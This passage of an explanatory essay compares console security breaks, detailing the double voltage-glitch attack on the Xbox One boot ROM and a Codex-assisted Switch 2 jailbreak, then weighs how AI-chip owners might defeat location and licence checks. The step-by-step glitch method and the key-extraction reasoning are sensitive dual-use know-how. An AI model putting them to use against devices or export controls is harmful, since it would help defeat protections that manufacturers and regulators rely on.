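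Two further defences shaped the attack. The first was random delay. The ROM executes about 300,000 instructions, and about half of them only waste time, in 37 stalls of unpredictable length. An attacker who drops the voltage at a fixed time after power-on will therefore hit a different instruction each time. For example, if the stalls before the target instruction can shift it to any of 1,000 positions, a glitch timed for one of those positions will miss 999 times in 1,000.

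The second was a memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which addresses the running code may use. The ROM divides the security processor's memory into 12 regions and gives each job, such as reading the flash memory, access only to what it needs. The CyberSec Guru calls these compartments jails. An attacker who uses a glitch to take over the flash-reading code can reach only that code's compartment. The ROM also passes 13 checkpoints and keeps a running hash of its progress, so it can halt if it skips a part or runs one out of order.

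### Seeing into a silent chip

Gaasedelen began in early 2024 and had never glitched a chip before. He could not read the ROM's code, and the chip gave him no information about what it was doing.

He started by recording the current drawn from the power supply. A processor draws slightly different amounts of current for different operations, so the recording gave a rough picture of the program. After he removed some components that smoothed the supply, he could make out distinct phases and the random stalls among them, but he still could not tell what the code was doing.

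His first successful glitch turned on the diagnostic codes. Early in the start-up, the ROM checks a fuse that controls whether it produces them. He dropped the voltage around that moment over hundreds of automatic restarts, until the check went wrong and the codes appeared on unmarked contacts on the circuit board. The codes then showed how far the ROM had got before each failure. Microsoft had left a factory tool in the ROM and relied on one check to keep it off, as Nvidia did with the test loader in the Tegra X2.

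The codes helped him study the ROM, but to time the attack he also needed events that happen at a steady interval before the instruction he wanted to hit. If he timed the attack from an event that came after a random stall, that stall no longer affected his timing. He found such events in the chip's traffic with the flash memory and in its fuse reads, which leave a faint electrical trace that he built an amplifier to pick up.

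Harrison and colleagues advise designers to watch for outputs that occur shortly before a sensitive step and could give an attacker a stable time reference. Microsoft had disabled the diagnostic codes, but the flash memory is a separate chip, so its traffic still had to cross the circuit board, where Gaasedelen could watch it. The fuse signal is even harder to remove, because a chip cannot read its fuses without drawing current.

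### Two glitches in one start

Gaasedelen attacked a copy operation in the ROM. The ROM has to copy the next loader's header from flash memory into the chip before it can check the signature on it. The owner controls the flash memory, so the processor briefly handles the attacker's data during the copy.

A routine that copies data uses the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. It first saves their existing values, including the address to which the processor should return, and restores them at the end. If a glitch spoils the restoring step, the registers still contain the copied data, and the processor takes its next address from them. Gaasedelen got this to work, but the memory protection unit confined him to the flash-reading compartment. To get out, he had to prevent the unit from switching on.

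1. The ROM goes through a loop that sets up the 12 memory regions. A short drop in voltage makes it leave the loop early and miss the instruction that turns the protection on.
2. The ROM carries on and begins to copy the header, which contains the attacker's program.
3. A second drop spoils the end of the copy, and the processor jumps to an address that the attacker chose.
4. That address is in the copied header. With the protection off, the processor runs it as a program.
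5. The program changes the values that the processor will restore when it returns to its privileged mode, which gives the attacker full control of the security processor.

The attacker's program starts running before the ROM has checked a signature or derived the keys for the next stage. Microsoft's two signatures on the loader, which use different kinds of mathematics, therefore don't stop it.

The 13 checkpoints did not stop this, presumably because they confirm only that the ROM has reached each point in the right order. After the first glitch it still does, but without the memory protection it should have set up. If the ROM had checked that the memory protection unit was on before accessing the flash memory, an attacker would have needed a third glitch to bypass that check.

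### How many restarts

Semiconductor Engineering gives each of the two glitches a success rate of about 1% when its settings are right. If they are independent, both succeed in

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of the starts. Finding the right settings took far more attempts, from about 100,000 to millions. Neither Semiconductor Engineering nor The CyberSec Guru gives the speed of the restarts. At one a second, 100,000 take 28 hours and a million take 11.6 days, with no need for anyone to sit beside the machine.

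The search took so long because of the second glitch. If a setting works 1% of the time, an attacker needs about 300 restarts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Gaasedelen could search for each glitch separately at first. But with the memory protection off, the right settings for the second glitch changed, so he had to look for them again while performing both glitches. If each glitch works 1% of the time, each candidate setting then needs about 30,000 restarts for the same confidence, and testing 100 candidates at one restart a second would take about 35 days. The CyberSec Guru reports that the repeated restarts wore out several of the console's storage chips, and that Gaasedelen replaced them with a tougher industrial type. He also used AI tools to write emulators of the ROM and the parts around it, which let him try out attacks without the hardware.

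Published figures for the finished attack disagree. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* reports about one success per million starts, while The CyberSec Guru says the attack succeeded within one to 30 minutes. At one restart a second, half an hour allows 1,800 attempts, which at odds of 1 in 10,000 gives only about a one-in-six chance of success. Either the equipment restarted the console several times a second or the attacker had improved on the 1% success rate. At one restart a second, odds of one in a million would mean an average wait of more than 11 days. That does not fit the live demonstration The CyberSec Guru describes, so the figure probably comes from the search for a working attack.

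If a third check had also failed 1% of the time, the attack would have succeeded once in a million starts, and an owner would have waited days each time they switched the console on. Each extra check like this multiplies the attacker's work by 100, while each extra byte of a key multiplies it by 256 and takes the designer almost no effort.

### What the attack opens and what it does not

Bliss works on the original Xbox One, which most accounts call the 2013 model. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had switched on circuits it had developed to detect sudden drops in voltage. A participant in crtasm's thread who had seen the talk says these circuits had not been fully debugged when the first consoles shipped. If that is right, the earliest consoles have their main defence against this attack turned off, and those made in early 2014 should be vulnerable too.

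TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says the technique does not work on the later One S and One X. These models split the security work between two processor cores, and Weston, in *Hardening with Hardware*, lists protection against glitches among the One X's features. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the circuit that reacts to the voltage detectors, but he has no plans to try. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of the technique for later models, or a modchip based on his work.

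On a vulnerable console, the attacker can run unsigned code at every level, from the boot code to the games, and Microsoft cannot fix this with an update. Gaasedelen read out the console's fuses and used its encryption hardware to decrypt the later boot stages. Because he had control before the keys changed, the protection that kept one version's secrets from another no longer worked. Like Lu with the Vita's key slots, he could use the keys whether or not he could read them.

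According to TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, the attack makes private keys accessible. Those can't include Microsoft's signing key, which no console contains, so a changed game or operating system will still fail the checks on any console that has not been glitched.

Decrypted software is easier to share. Microsoft sends the same system software to many consoles, so one glitched machine should be enough to decrypt it for everyone looking for mistakes in it. Any mistake they found might also be present on newer models that run the same code, but Microsoft could fix it there with an update, as it had planned for.

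The practical uses Gaasedelen described are repairs, and he said he did not do the work to help people copy games. The Xbox One pairs its disc drive with its motherboard, so an owner who replaces the drive has to move the old drive's circuit board to the new one. The storage chip also wears out, and corrupted data on it can stop the console from starting. An owner who controls the boot process can work around these problems, and archivists can decrypt games before the online services close.

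Using the attack costs far less than finding it did. According to The CyberSec Guru, an owner needs a cheap microcontroller, three or four wires and a few other parts, and has to remove small components from the board to fit them. The parts cost far less than Microsoft's $600 limit. The attack also stays within Microsoft's other limits, because it never touches the silicon and works through the power supply pins, which are as exposed as any others.

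### Strong lock or little interest?

Some commentators say the Xbox One lasted so long because few people were interested in breaking it. Most of its games also run on a PC, and, as Kotaku notes, Microsoft has let owners install their own software through a developer mode since 2016.

The history of the attack gives this some support. One person with no experience of glitching needed about two years, so someone equally persistent who started when the console went on sale might have broken it around 2016. That person would have had a harder time, though, without Chen's public explanation of the design and the emulators that AI tools helped Gaasedelen write. According to crtasm's thread, Gaasedelen's talk drew heavily on Chen's explanation.

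Lack of interest doesn't fully explain why the Xbox One lasted twelve years. Some people were interested enough to write exploits in 2024, and they still got no further than the compartments they had broken into. The effort a determined attacker needed is a better measure of the console's security than the number of years it lasted. Huang, in his spare time, had a working tap on the first Xbox a little over three months after its release. Gaasedelen took about two years to reach the same point in the Xbox One's start-up, and his method works only on the earliest version of the console.

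## What did the break-ins cost, and what besides engineering set how long a console lasted?

Once one person has found an attack, other owners only have to apply it. Those who copy Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One, for example, don't have to repeat his two years of work. How long a console lasts also depends on how many people attack it, what they want from it and what they risk by trying.

### Twelve consoles side by side

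The table gives an early public break of each console's boot code or system software. A dash stands where published accounts give no price.

| Console | On sale | Break counted | Time between | Physical access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | March 2000 | Modchips, by May 2002 | At most 26 months | Open and solder | – |
| Xbox | November 2001 | Boot key read from a bus, February 2002 | 3 months | Open and solder | About $50 a board, plus a recorder Huang already had |
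| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Hypervisor mistake, November 2006 | 12 months | An altered disc, in a modified drive or swapped in by hand | – |
| Wii | November 2006 | Unsigned code shown, December 2007 | 13 months | Open and bridge memory lines | – |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Pulse on the memory bus, January 2010 | 38 months | Open and solder | – |
| 3DS | February 2011 | Commercial cartridge for copied games, 2013 | About 2½ years | None | – |
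| PlayStation Vita | December 2011 | Software jailbreak, July 2016 | 55 months | None | Under $1,000 for Lu's later extraction of the keys |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Linux shown running, December 2015 | 25 months | Open and solder to copy the software, then none | – |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Part of the operating system, 2024; boot ROM, early 2026 | Over 10 years; over 12 years | None; open and solder | A few cheap parts for the boot ROM |
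| Switch | March 2017 | Boot ROM error, April 2018 | 13 months | Short one contact, case closed | A paper clip and a USB cable |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | Operating system core, October 2022 | 23 months | None | – |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | A system service, October 2026 | 16 months | None | A $25 app |

Hackers broke eight of the twelve consoles within 26 months. The PlayStation 4 and 5 each lasted less time than the PlayStation 3.

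These intervals depend on what one counts as a break. The Xbox's is three months if it ends with Huang's working tap and six if it ends with his published memo, while the list in Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives four. That list and GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* both give the Wii one month, but Team Twiizers first showed its own code running after thirteen. The Switch 2's interval could be zero, because David Buchanan got the console to draw a picture of his own on launch day, according to Gamepressure's *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1*. His program never left the restricted area where ordinary apps run, though. The sixteen-month figure comes from Gameliner's *Nintendo Switch 2 gejailbreakt met hulp van OpenAI Codex*.

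The first public break may also not be the first break. fail0verflow copied the PlayStation 4's software about a year before it showed Linux running on the console. Researchers showed their own programs running on the Switch at a conference four months before anyone published the boot ROM error. Some people never publish because Nintendo pays for private reports of flaws. Others, like Steil's group, keep a flaw secret in case the manufacturer fixes the one already in use.

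A console can last longer because few people are attacking it. By Steil's account, Nintendo's GameCube had rather weak security but lasted twelve months, because much of the hacker community was busy with the more powerful Xbox. The Xbox 360 was far better protected and also lasted twelve months. Steil nevertheless saw "a pretty clear correlation" between the quality of a security system and the time hackers needed to break it, though his own list supports this only loosely. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) compares four consoles and lists only the Xbox 360 as having memory that was both encrypted and checked. The PlayStation 3 lacked that combination and lasted three times as long as the Xbox 360.

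### A cost paid once and a cost paid per console

Let $F$ be the cost of finding an attack and $c$ the cost of applying it to one console. If $N$ owners use the attack and each gains $v$, it pays for them as a group when

$$vN > F + cN$$

If $v$ is greater than $c$, this is the same as

$$N > \frac{F}{v - c}$$

Suppose that finding an attack costs $50,000, applying it costs $20 and each owner gains $100, perhaps by playing copied games. These figures are invented. The attack pays for more than

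$$\frac{50{,}000}{100 - 20} = 625$$

consoles. If applying it costs $150, every owner loses $50, and the attack never pays, however many people use it.

For a popular console, $N$ can be very large. By the end of 2010, bushing and colleagues counted over 70 million Wiis, 40 million Xbox 360s and 35 million PlayStation 3s sold. Most owners never modify their consoles, though. According to the group's slides, the Homebrew Channel, its menu for running unofficial programs on the Wii, had one million users when Nintendo had sold 73 million consoles, or about 1.4%. Still, a discovery cost of $50,000 spread over a million users is five cents each. Doubling it would add five cents per user, while raising $c$ by $30 would add $30. A manufacturer with a popular console therefore gains more from making an attack hard to repeat than from making it hard to find.

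Microsoft's $600 limit for the Xbox One applied to $c$, the cost of hacking each console. Hackers lowered $c$ on most other consoles, for example by moving from soldered modchips to saved games on the first Xbox.

The formula treats $F$ as known in advance, but nobody knows beforehand whether an attack exists. A commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* who appears to be Felix Domke, the Xbox 360 hacker, argued that this is why companies seldom pay for the original work. Nobody can spend a fixed sum and be sure of getting a hack, so who would invest? If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the condition becomes

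$$N > \frac{F}{p\,(v - c)}$$

The hypothetical attack needs more than 2,500 consoles if its chance of success, $p$, is one in four. Companies tend to get involved after somebody has shown that an attack works, when $p$ is close to one.

Very little of $F$ is equipment. The same commenter put Huang's equipment at under $200 and recalled him saying that he had ruined only one console. The larger cost was Huang's time. At $100 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, three weeks of evenings at 20 hours a week comes to $6,000. Huang worked without pay, as did most of the other people in the table. A business can therefore use the formula to decide whether to pay for an attack, but the formula can't predict whether a hobbyist will do the work anyway.

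### Did official Linux keep hackers away?

Steil thinks manufacturers can reduce the number of people who attack a console by giving some of them what they want. He ends his discussion of the sixth mistake on his list, using one security system against several groups of attackers, with the line "When you are fair, people don't fight you." As evidence, he says that Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2 and that no Linux hacker attacked it. From 2002 Sony sold American and European owners a kit with a hard disk, a keyboard and a version of Linux.

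This didn't keep the PlayStation 2 closed. Others sold modchips for it, mainly to people who wanted to play copied games. Steil claims only that Sony gained time by having fewer attackers, and the PlayStation 2 did last longer than the Xbox. But he goes further in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, writing that nobody made any of the hacks in his list to run copied games, even though the list's first row gives piracy as the reason for hacking the PlayStation 2.

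The PlayStation 3 is a better test, because Sony changed its policy while the hardware stayed much the same. Sony allowed Linux at first, left it out of the slimmer model of September 2009 and removed it from older consoles in April 2010. Hotz announced his attack between the two changes, in January 2010. In August an Australian company, OzMods, announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners run copied games. In December fail0verflow showed how it had calculated Sony's signing key.

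Bushing and colleagues count from the day the PlayStation 3 was closed and find that it lasted 12 months, which was typical for its time. GamesIndustry.biz reports that fail0verflow gave the removal of Linux as its motive, and according to Engadget, the group said it aimed to run Linux on every PlayStation 3. The group also claimed that the console had seemed hack-proof only because nobody had really been trying until then, according to The Escapist's *Hacker Group Gives Video Tour of PS3 Security System*.

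This fits Steil's explanation, but the order of events makes the link less clear. Hotz attacked three months before Sony removed Linux from existing consoles. Steil answers that the slim model provoked Hotz. Some of Steil's readers disagreed, and one thought Hotz had simply wanted to be first. PSJailbreak came out four months after the removal, and readers doubted that anyone could find a flaw, build a product around it and manufacture it in that time. Steil grants that piracy seems to have been a key motive for PSJailbreak.

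Hackers also attacked the console while Sony still allowed Linux. The timeline in bushing and colleagues' slides lists an exploit that reached the graphics chip, the main component Linux users were not allowed to use. Hotz then started from Linux when he attacked the hypervisor. Allowing Linux kept some people content, but it also let anyone run their own programs right next to the hypervisor, which guarded everything else. In the formula, this lowered both $F$ and the number of people willing to take it on.

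People who hack consoles have reasons to describe their motives favorably. One reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking* said he had developed a hack for copied games and had added measures against copying only to protect himself. His account is anonymous, but the public record of who used such hacks is consistent with it. fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* describes a large and productive community of hobbyist programmers on the Wii, whose work, from early on, also helped people who wanted copied games. On the PlayStation 3, by the group's account, practically the only users of its published exploits were those interested in piracy. Linux worked again, but few people wanted it unless they had already been running it.

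Few owners wanted Linux, but that doesn't refute Steil, because a handful of capable people who care about it is enough to break a console. Some of those people say they did care about it on the PlayStation 3, and no other console offers such a clear comparison of before and after Linux was removed. Steil's boldest claim, that the PlayStation 3 would never have been hacked if Sony had kept Linux, goes beyond the evidence, because people who wanted copied games would still have had a reason to look for weaknesses.

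The Xbox One's years without a public break-in at most partly support him. Microsoft did not add developer mode, which lets owners run their own programs, until 2016, and nobody publicly broke the console before then either. In the same period hackers got Linux running on the PlayStation 4, which went on sale in the same month and offered hobbyists nothing official. Careful design is the most likely reason the Xbox One was secure at first, though developer mode may have helped to keep people away later. Developer mode did not satisfy those who wanted to copy, repair or preserve games, which are the uses that the attacks of 2024 and 2026 served.

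### Lawyers, courts and bans

Manufacturers can also raise the costs of an attack without changing the console. They can sue the person who pays $F$ or sells the result, and a ban from online services adds to $c$ for each owner.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works or selling tools for doing so. Steil reports that Huang put the contents of the Xbox's flash chip on his website and received a phone call from one of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft never sued him, and MIT published his memo, with the method in full, a few months later. The law still made publication slower and more worrying for Huang. The publisher he had first signed with dropped his book for fear of the DMCA, and he had to find another way to publish it.

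In January 2011, after Hotz had published one of the PlayStation 3's most important keys, Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow in California. Hotz settled that spring, admitting no wrongdoing but accepting an order that barred him from bypassing Sony's protections again. The key stayed in circulation, and activists calling themselves Anonymous attacked Sony's websites in protest. The suit ended Hotz's work on Sony's consoles, but fail0verflow went on to attack the PlayStation 4.

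Courts have treated the sellers of modchips very differently from one case to the next:

- The High Court of Australia ruled in 2005, in *Stevens v Sony*, that a man who sold PlayStation modchips had not broken the copyright law of the time. Parliament tightened the law afterwards.
- In 2010 an Australian court stopped the sale of PSJailbreak. Hobbyists had by then worked out how the device did its job and made the exploit run on several other gadgets, so an owner no longer needed the original.
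- US prosecutors charged Matthew Crippen, a student in California, with modifying Xbox 360s for money, and dropped the case in December 2010 after the trial had begun.
- In February 2022 a US court sentenced Gary Bowser, who worked for the modchip seller Team Xecuter, to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo millions of dollars.

Bowser's sentence is the clearest case of deterrence, because it punished a business with employees, customers and a bank account. It did not make the Switch harder to modify, because hobbyists had published their method, and owners could use the free software and a cheap microcontroller instead of Team Xecuter's modchip.

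The DMCA also restricts people who pose little threat to the manufacturer. Every three years the Library of Congress considers requests for new exceptions to the law. In 2021 it allowed owners to bypass a console's protection to repair the disc drive, provided they restore the protection afterwards. The exception doesn't cover selling a tool for the repair, so it is of little use to owners who can't build one. An Xbox One owner could lawfully use Gaasedelen's work to repair a broken drive, but the exception didn't make that work legal to sell.

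Bans from online services affect individual owners, who are seldom sued. In November 2009 Microsoft banned as many as a million modified Xbox 360s, by some press estimates. The makers of modified drive software responded with new versions meant to escape detection, according to a reader of *Playstation 3 Hacking*. In June 2025, the month the Switch 2 went on sale, owners reported bans after using MiG Flash, a cartridge that holds copies of games, according to BuzzArena's *Il demande à Codex de jailbreak la Switch 2*. The same article says that Nintendo had changed its terms of use before the launch to let it make a console unusable if the owner bypasses its protections.

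How much a ban deters depends on the owner. Take the invented attack again, with $c$ at $20, and suppose that an owner values online play at $200 and has a one-in-four chance of losing it. The expected loss is $50, which raises $c$ to $70, and the attack now needs more than

$$\frac{50{,}000}{100 - 70} \approx 1{,}667$$

consoles to pay. For an owner who never goes online, $c$ stays at $20. Neither does a ban affect somebody who buys a second-hand console just to study it, and such people find most of the attacks. Bans therefore protect online games and shop sales fairly well while leaving discovery almost untouched.

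### The Switch 2 and a coding agent

In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid, a security researcher also known as pepsipu, published what he believes is the first jailbreak of the Switch 2, which he made with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026) describes how he first tried to leave the whole job to Codex. He connected an old Switch and a Switch 2 to devices that let Codex press the controller buttons and see the screen. When the Switch 2 crashed, somebody had to press its power button, so he fitted a Bluetooth gadget made for flicking light switches to do it.

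He then gave Codex the goal of running its own code on the console. A caption in his article, "make no mistakes", circulated as if it were the whole instruction, and he had to explain that it was a joke. The unattended attempt failed. Codex used a known flaw to get some control over the console's web browser, but the Switch 2 protects its browser against the usual next steps. Programs can run the browser's code but can't read it, the processor checks a cryptographic signature on the addresses it jumps to, and most jumps can go only to functions of the expected type.

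To get round these protections, Hajhamid turned to games made for the first Switch, which also run on the Switch 2 but were built without them. Hackers had broken the first Switch completely long before, so he could decrypt and read its games. He chose SmileBASIC 4, an app for writing simple programs, because an earlier version had let hackers into the 3DS. The app cost $25 in Nintendo's online shop, according to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026).

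Codex found a mistake in how the app removes items from a list. Before removing them, the app adds the starting position to the number of items and checks that the sum does not go past the end of the list. It stores the sum as a 32-bit number that may be negative, and the largest value that fits is 2,147,483,647. A position of 1.5 billion and a count of 1 billion, for example, come out as

$$2{,}500{,}000{,}000 - 2^{32} = -1{,}794{,}967{,}296$$

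which is less than the length of any list, so the check passes. The app then copies data from outside the list into it, and a program can use that data to read and change memory it should never reach.

This gave control of one app. Next, several copies of Codex searched the system's services for flaws, and most chose the sound and local wireless play services, where others had found mistakes before. Hajhamid chose the service that handles files, because on the first Switch it could provide decrypted code and because Nintendo had probably not changed it much. The service had a classic buffer overflow, because it copied certain file paths into a fixed-size space without checking that they would fit.

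The Switch 2 jailbreak lets an owner run unofficial programs, alter games and back up saved games. Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) reports that it doesn't reach the core of the operating system, that in its published form it can't start copied commercial games, and that the owner has to repeat it after every restart.

Nintendo responded to the jailbreak quickly and without public comment. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that SmileBASIC 4 had disappeared from the shop by 23 October. On 10 November, 19 days after Hajhamid announced the jailbreak, Nintendo released an update that apparently fixed the system flaw. Doolan quotes OatmealDome, who follows Nintendo's software closely, as saying that the flaws in SmileBASIC and another game still exist but no longer let anyone escape from the game. Gezine,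 the PlayStation 5 hacker, had judged the work genuine but thought it "too early to burn the exploit".

Hajhamid describes about two weeks of substantial effort, although according to BuzzArena's headline the AI hacked the console "sans difficulté" (without difficulty). At the illustrative $100 an hour, two full working weeks come to $8,000, which is cheap for a console that had been on sale for sixteen months. But nobody knows how long he would have needed without Codex, and much of what made the job possible came from earlier hackers, who had opened the first Switch and shown that SmileBASIC was a promising target. Hajhamid made both of the choices that led to a working attack. Codex did the skilled and tedious work of finding the first flaw and turning it into control of the app. Two copies of Codex also worked at the same time, each on its own console.

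His demonstration is stronger evidence of falling labour costs than the jailbreak itself. To show what the jailbreak could do, he added new characters to *Mario Kart World*, a game whose source code he did not have. Codex did all the programming in a day. Gaasedelen used AI tools in a similar way to write emulators for the Xbox One. In both cases, a person knew what to build and the tool saved weeks of programming.

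If such tools keep getting better, $F$ will fall. In the invented example, cutting it from $50,000 to $5,000 lowers the number of consoles needed from 625 to 63, so even an unpopular console would be worth attacking. With $c$ at $150, the attack still never pays. A lower $F$ matters most for software attacks, because applying one costs an owner almost nothing, but manufacturers can also repair them with an update. Nintendo can run the same kind of tool on its own code without having to decrypt it first.

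## How close is the owner of an AI chip to the owner of a console?

Most companies train and run large AI models on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia makes most of those. The United States restricts their export to China but cannot reliably tell where a chip goes after it leaves the country. Some researchers and members of Congress therefore want AI chips to carry governance hardware, which would let a government, treaty body or manufacturer verify or limit how an owner uses a chip. An owner who wanted to escape those limits would have physical access to the chip, as a console's owner does to the console.

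### Location, licence and record

The first job would be to confirm where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method that uses "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a key that proves its identity, and the server measures the time $t$ until the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, at speed $c_0$, so the chip can be no further away than

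$$d = \frac{c_0\, t}{2}$$

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that replies that quickly to a Malaysian server can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, since the network may have caused the delay.

The location check relies on the speed of light, which the owner can't change. But an owner who copied the key out of the chip could put it on a computer in Malaysia, which would answer the check while the chip worked in China. The check is therefore only as secure as the key.

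The second job would be to require a renewable licence. A regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, and the chip checks the signature with a public key and stops working when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), describes an offline version. The chip's check is close to the one a console makes on its loader, and an owner could attack it in the same ways, by glitching the check or by restoring an old record of how much of the licence the chip has used.

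The third would be to sign a record of the chip's work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a hash of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the hashes with the developer's account of the training. To cheat, an owner would have to extract the signing key or make the chip record something false.

### What the law requires and what Nvidia offers

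In early December 2026 no US law required any of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require part of it by directing the Commerce Department to mandate a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a 42–0 committee vote for the House version in March 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century but had not yet passed this time.

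*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, is a detailed version of the text. It accepts audits at the customer's site, regular statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks with landmark servers. Commerce would have a year to introduce the requirement. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, anything else that might hinder a chip's work, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The final text may differ, though Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little.

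Under rules like these, a smuggled chip would keep working. Its owner could disconnect it from the internet and lose only Nvidia's help. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, originally planned a stricter rule that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that he will propose next year that advanced chips verify a licence before they can connect.

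Nvidia already offers a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a read-only program that sends data from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the chips sign measurements of their own firmware, and its servers compare them with the expected values every day. This check, known as attestation, works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) adds that Nvidia can estimate which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

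The tool was voluntary at first. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* judged it unlikely to hinder smuggling, because operators could decline to install it and Nvidia could not use it to switch off a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that Nvidia also did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool, which it said covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia named no penalty for customers that don't comply.

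The *Congressional letter on Nvidia AI chips* from Rep. Amo's office cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The smugglers didn't have to defeat any lock to do this.

Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's own representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system based on reply times would cost less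 than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The console record has some bearing on the separate question of how much it would cost an owner to defeat the system.

### Two owners

| | Console owner | AI chip owner |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Usually some that every console of the model shares | An identity key that differs from chip to chip |
| Contact with the manufacturer | Updates and online play | Software, repairs and the next order; none if the chip is smuggled |
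| Value of one unit | A few hundred dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Units needed | One | Often thousands, working together |
| Attacker's resources | Mostly hobbyists' spare time | Companies and states |
| Must the attack escape inspection? | Only to avoid an online ban | Yes, in a data centre that inspectors can visit |

Per-device keys help the regulator. An owner who extracts the key from one AI chip can use it to answer location checks only as that chip, and a central registry could flag a key used in two places. By contrast, the key Huang read from one Xbox was the same in all of them. But if the boot ROM of an AI chip had a mistake like the Switch's, an owner might still use the same program to extract the key from every chip of that generation. The licence scheme also depends on a single valuable secret, the regulator's signing key. Sony kept its equivalent key out of its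 consoles but still exposed it through careless signatures.

Contact with the manufacturer helps the regulator only while the owner needs that contact. A cloud company that wants repairs and next year's chips has a lot to lose if its chips stop responding to the manufacturer, probably more than a player who loses online games. A smuggler's customer has already given up official support. A licence that needed renewal would change this, because a chip would stop working without it. Under a 90-day licence, a diverted chip would work for at most 90 days unless its owner broke the check.

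The owner of an AI chip has an advantage over the owner of a console because the chip is worth more, so a method that would be absurdly expensive for a console may be worth its cost. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also contrasted gaming with AI chips to argue for tighter controls. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia could sell to anyone if the matter were only "war games on Xbox", but that "this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions".

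Someone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of chips, so an attack that takes an hour of soldering per chip would take thousands of hours. Console owners each did that work on their own machine for free. But data centres restart their chips much less often than players restart consoles. A glitch that an owner has to repeat at every start is a nuisance on an Xbox One, but may matter little on a chip that runs for weeks.

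An AI chip owner's clearest advantage over a console owner is greater resources. Microsoft could leave attacks on the silicon out of its plans for the Xbox One, but Harrison and colleagues say that critical systems with state adversaries need defences against attacks on both the board and the chip. Console makers learned of most attacks because hackers announced them. A state has no reason to publish what it finds, and far fewer hobbyists can afford an AI chip to experiment on, so a regulator might go on trusting a broken chip for years.

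The regulator's best advantage is that the owner of an AI chip has to hide any tampering from inspectors, whereas no console maker could send someone to look inside its customers' machines. The regulator loses this advantage if the chips are in a country that refuses inspectors.

### Ten thousand chips

The cost formula from the console attacks also works for a cluster with a single owner. Finding an attack costs $F$, applying it to each unit costs $c$, and each unit yields $v$. Nvidia sells most of its AI chips inside complete servers and publishes no price list. When it launched Blackwell in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, and the newer Vera Rubin probably costs more.

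At $35,000 a chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips is worth $350 million. If the chips won't run without a licence, removing the licence check is worth their full price. The assumed cost of finding an attack is $10 million, far more than anyone is known to have spent on a console. That figure and the costs per chip in the table are invented.

| Method | Cost per chip, $c$ | Total for 10,000 chips | Share of the chips' value | Chips needed for the attack to pay |
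|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that a program can exploit on every chip | $10 | $10.1 million | 3% | 286 |
| A small circuit fitted to each board | $1,000 | $20 million | 6% | 295 |
| Opening every chip to read its key | $40,000 | $410 million | 117% | Never pays |

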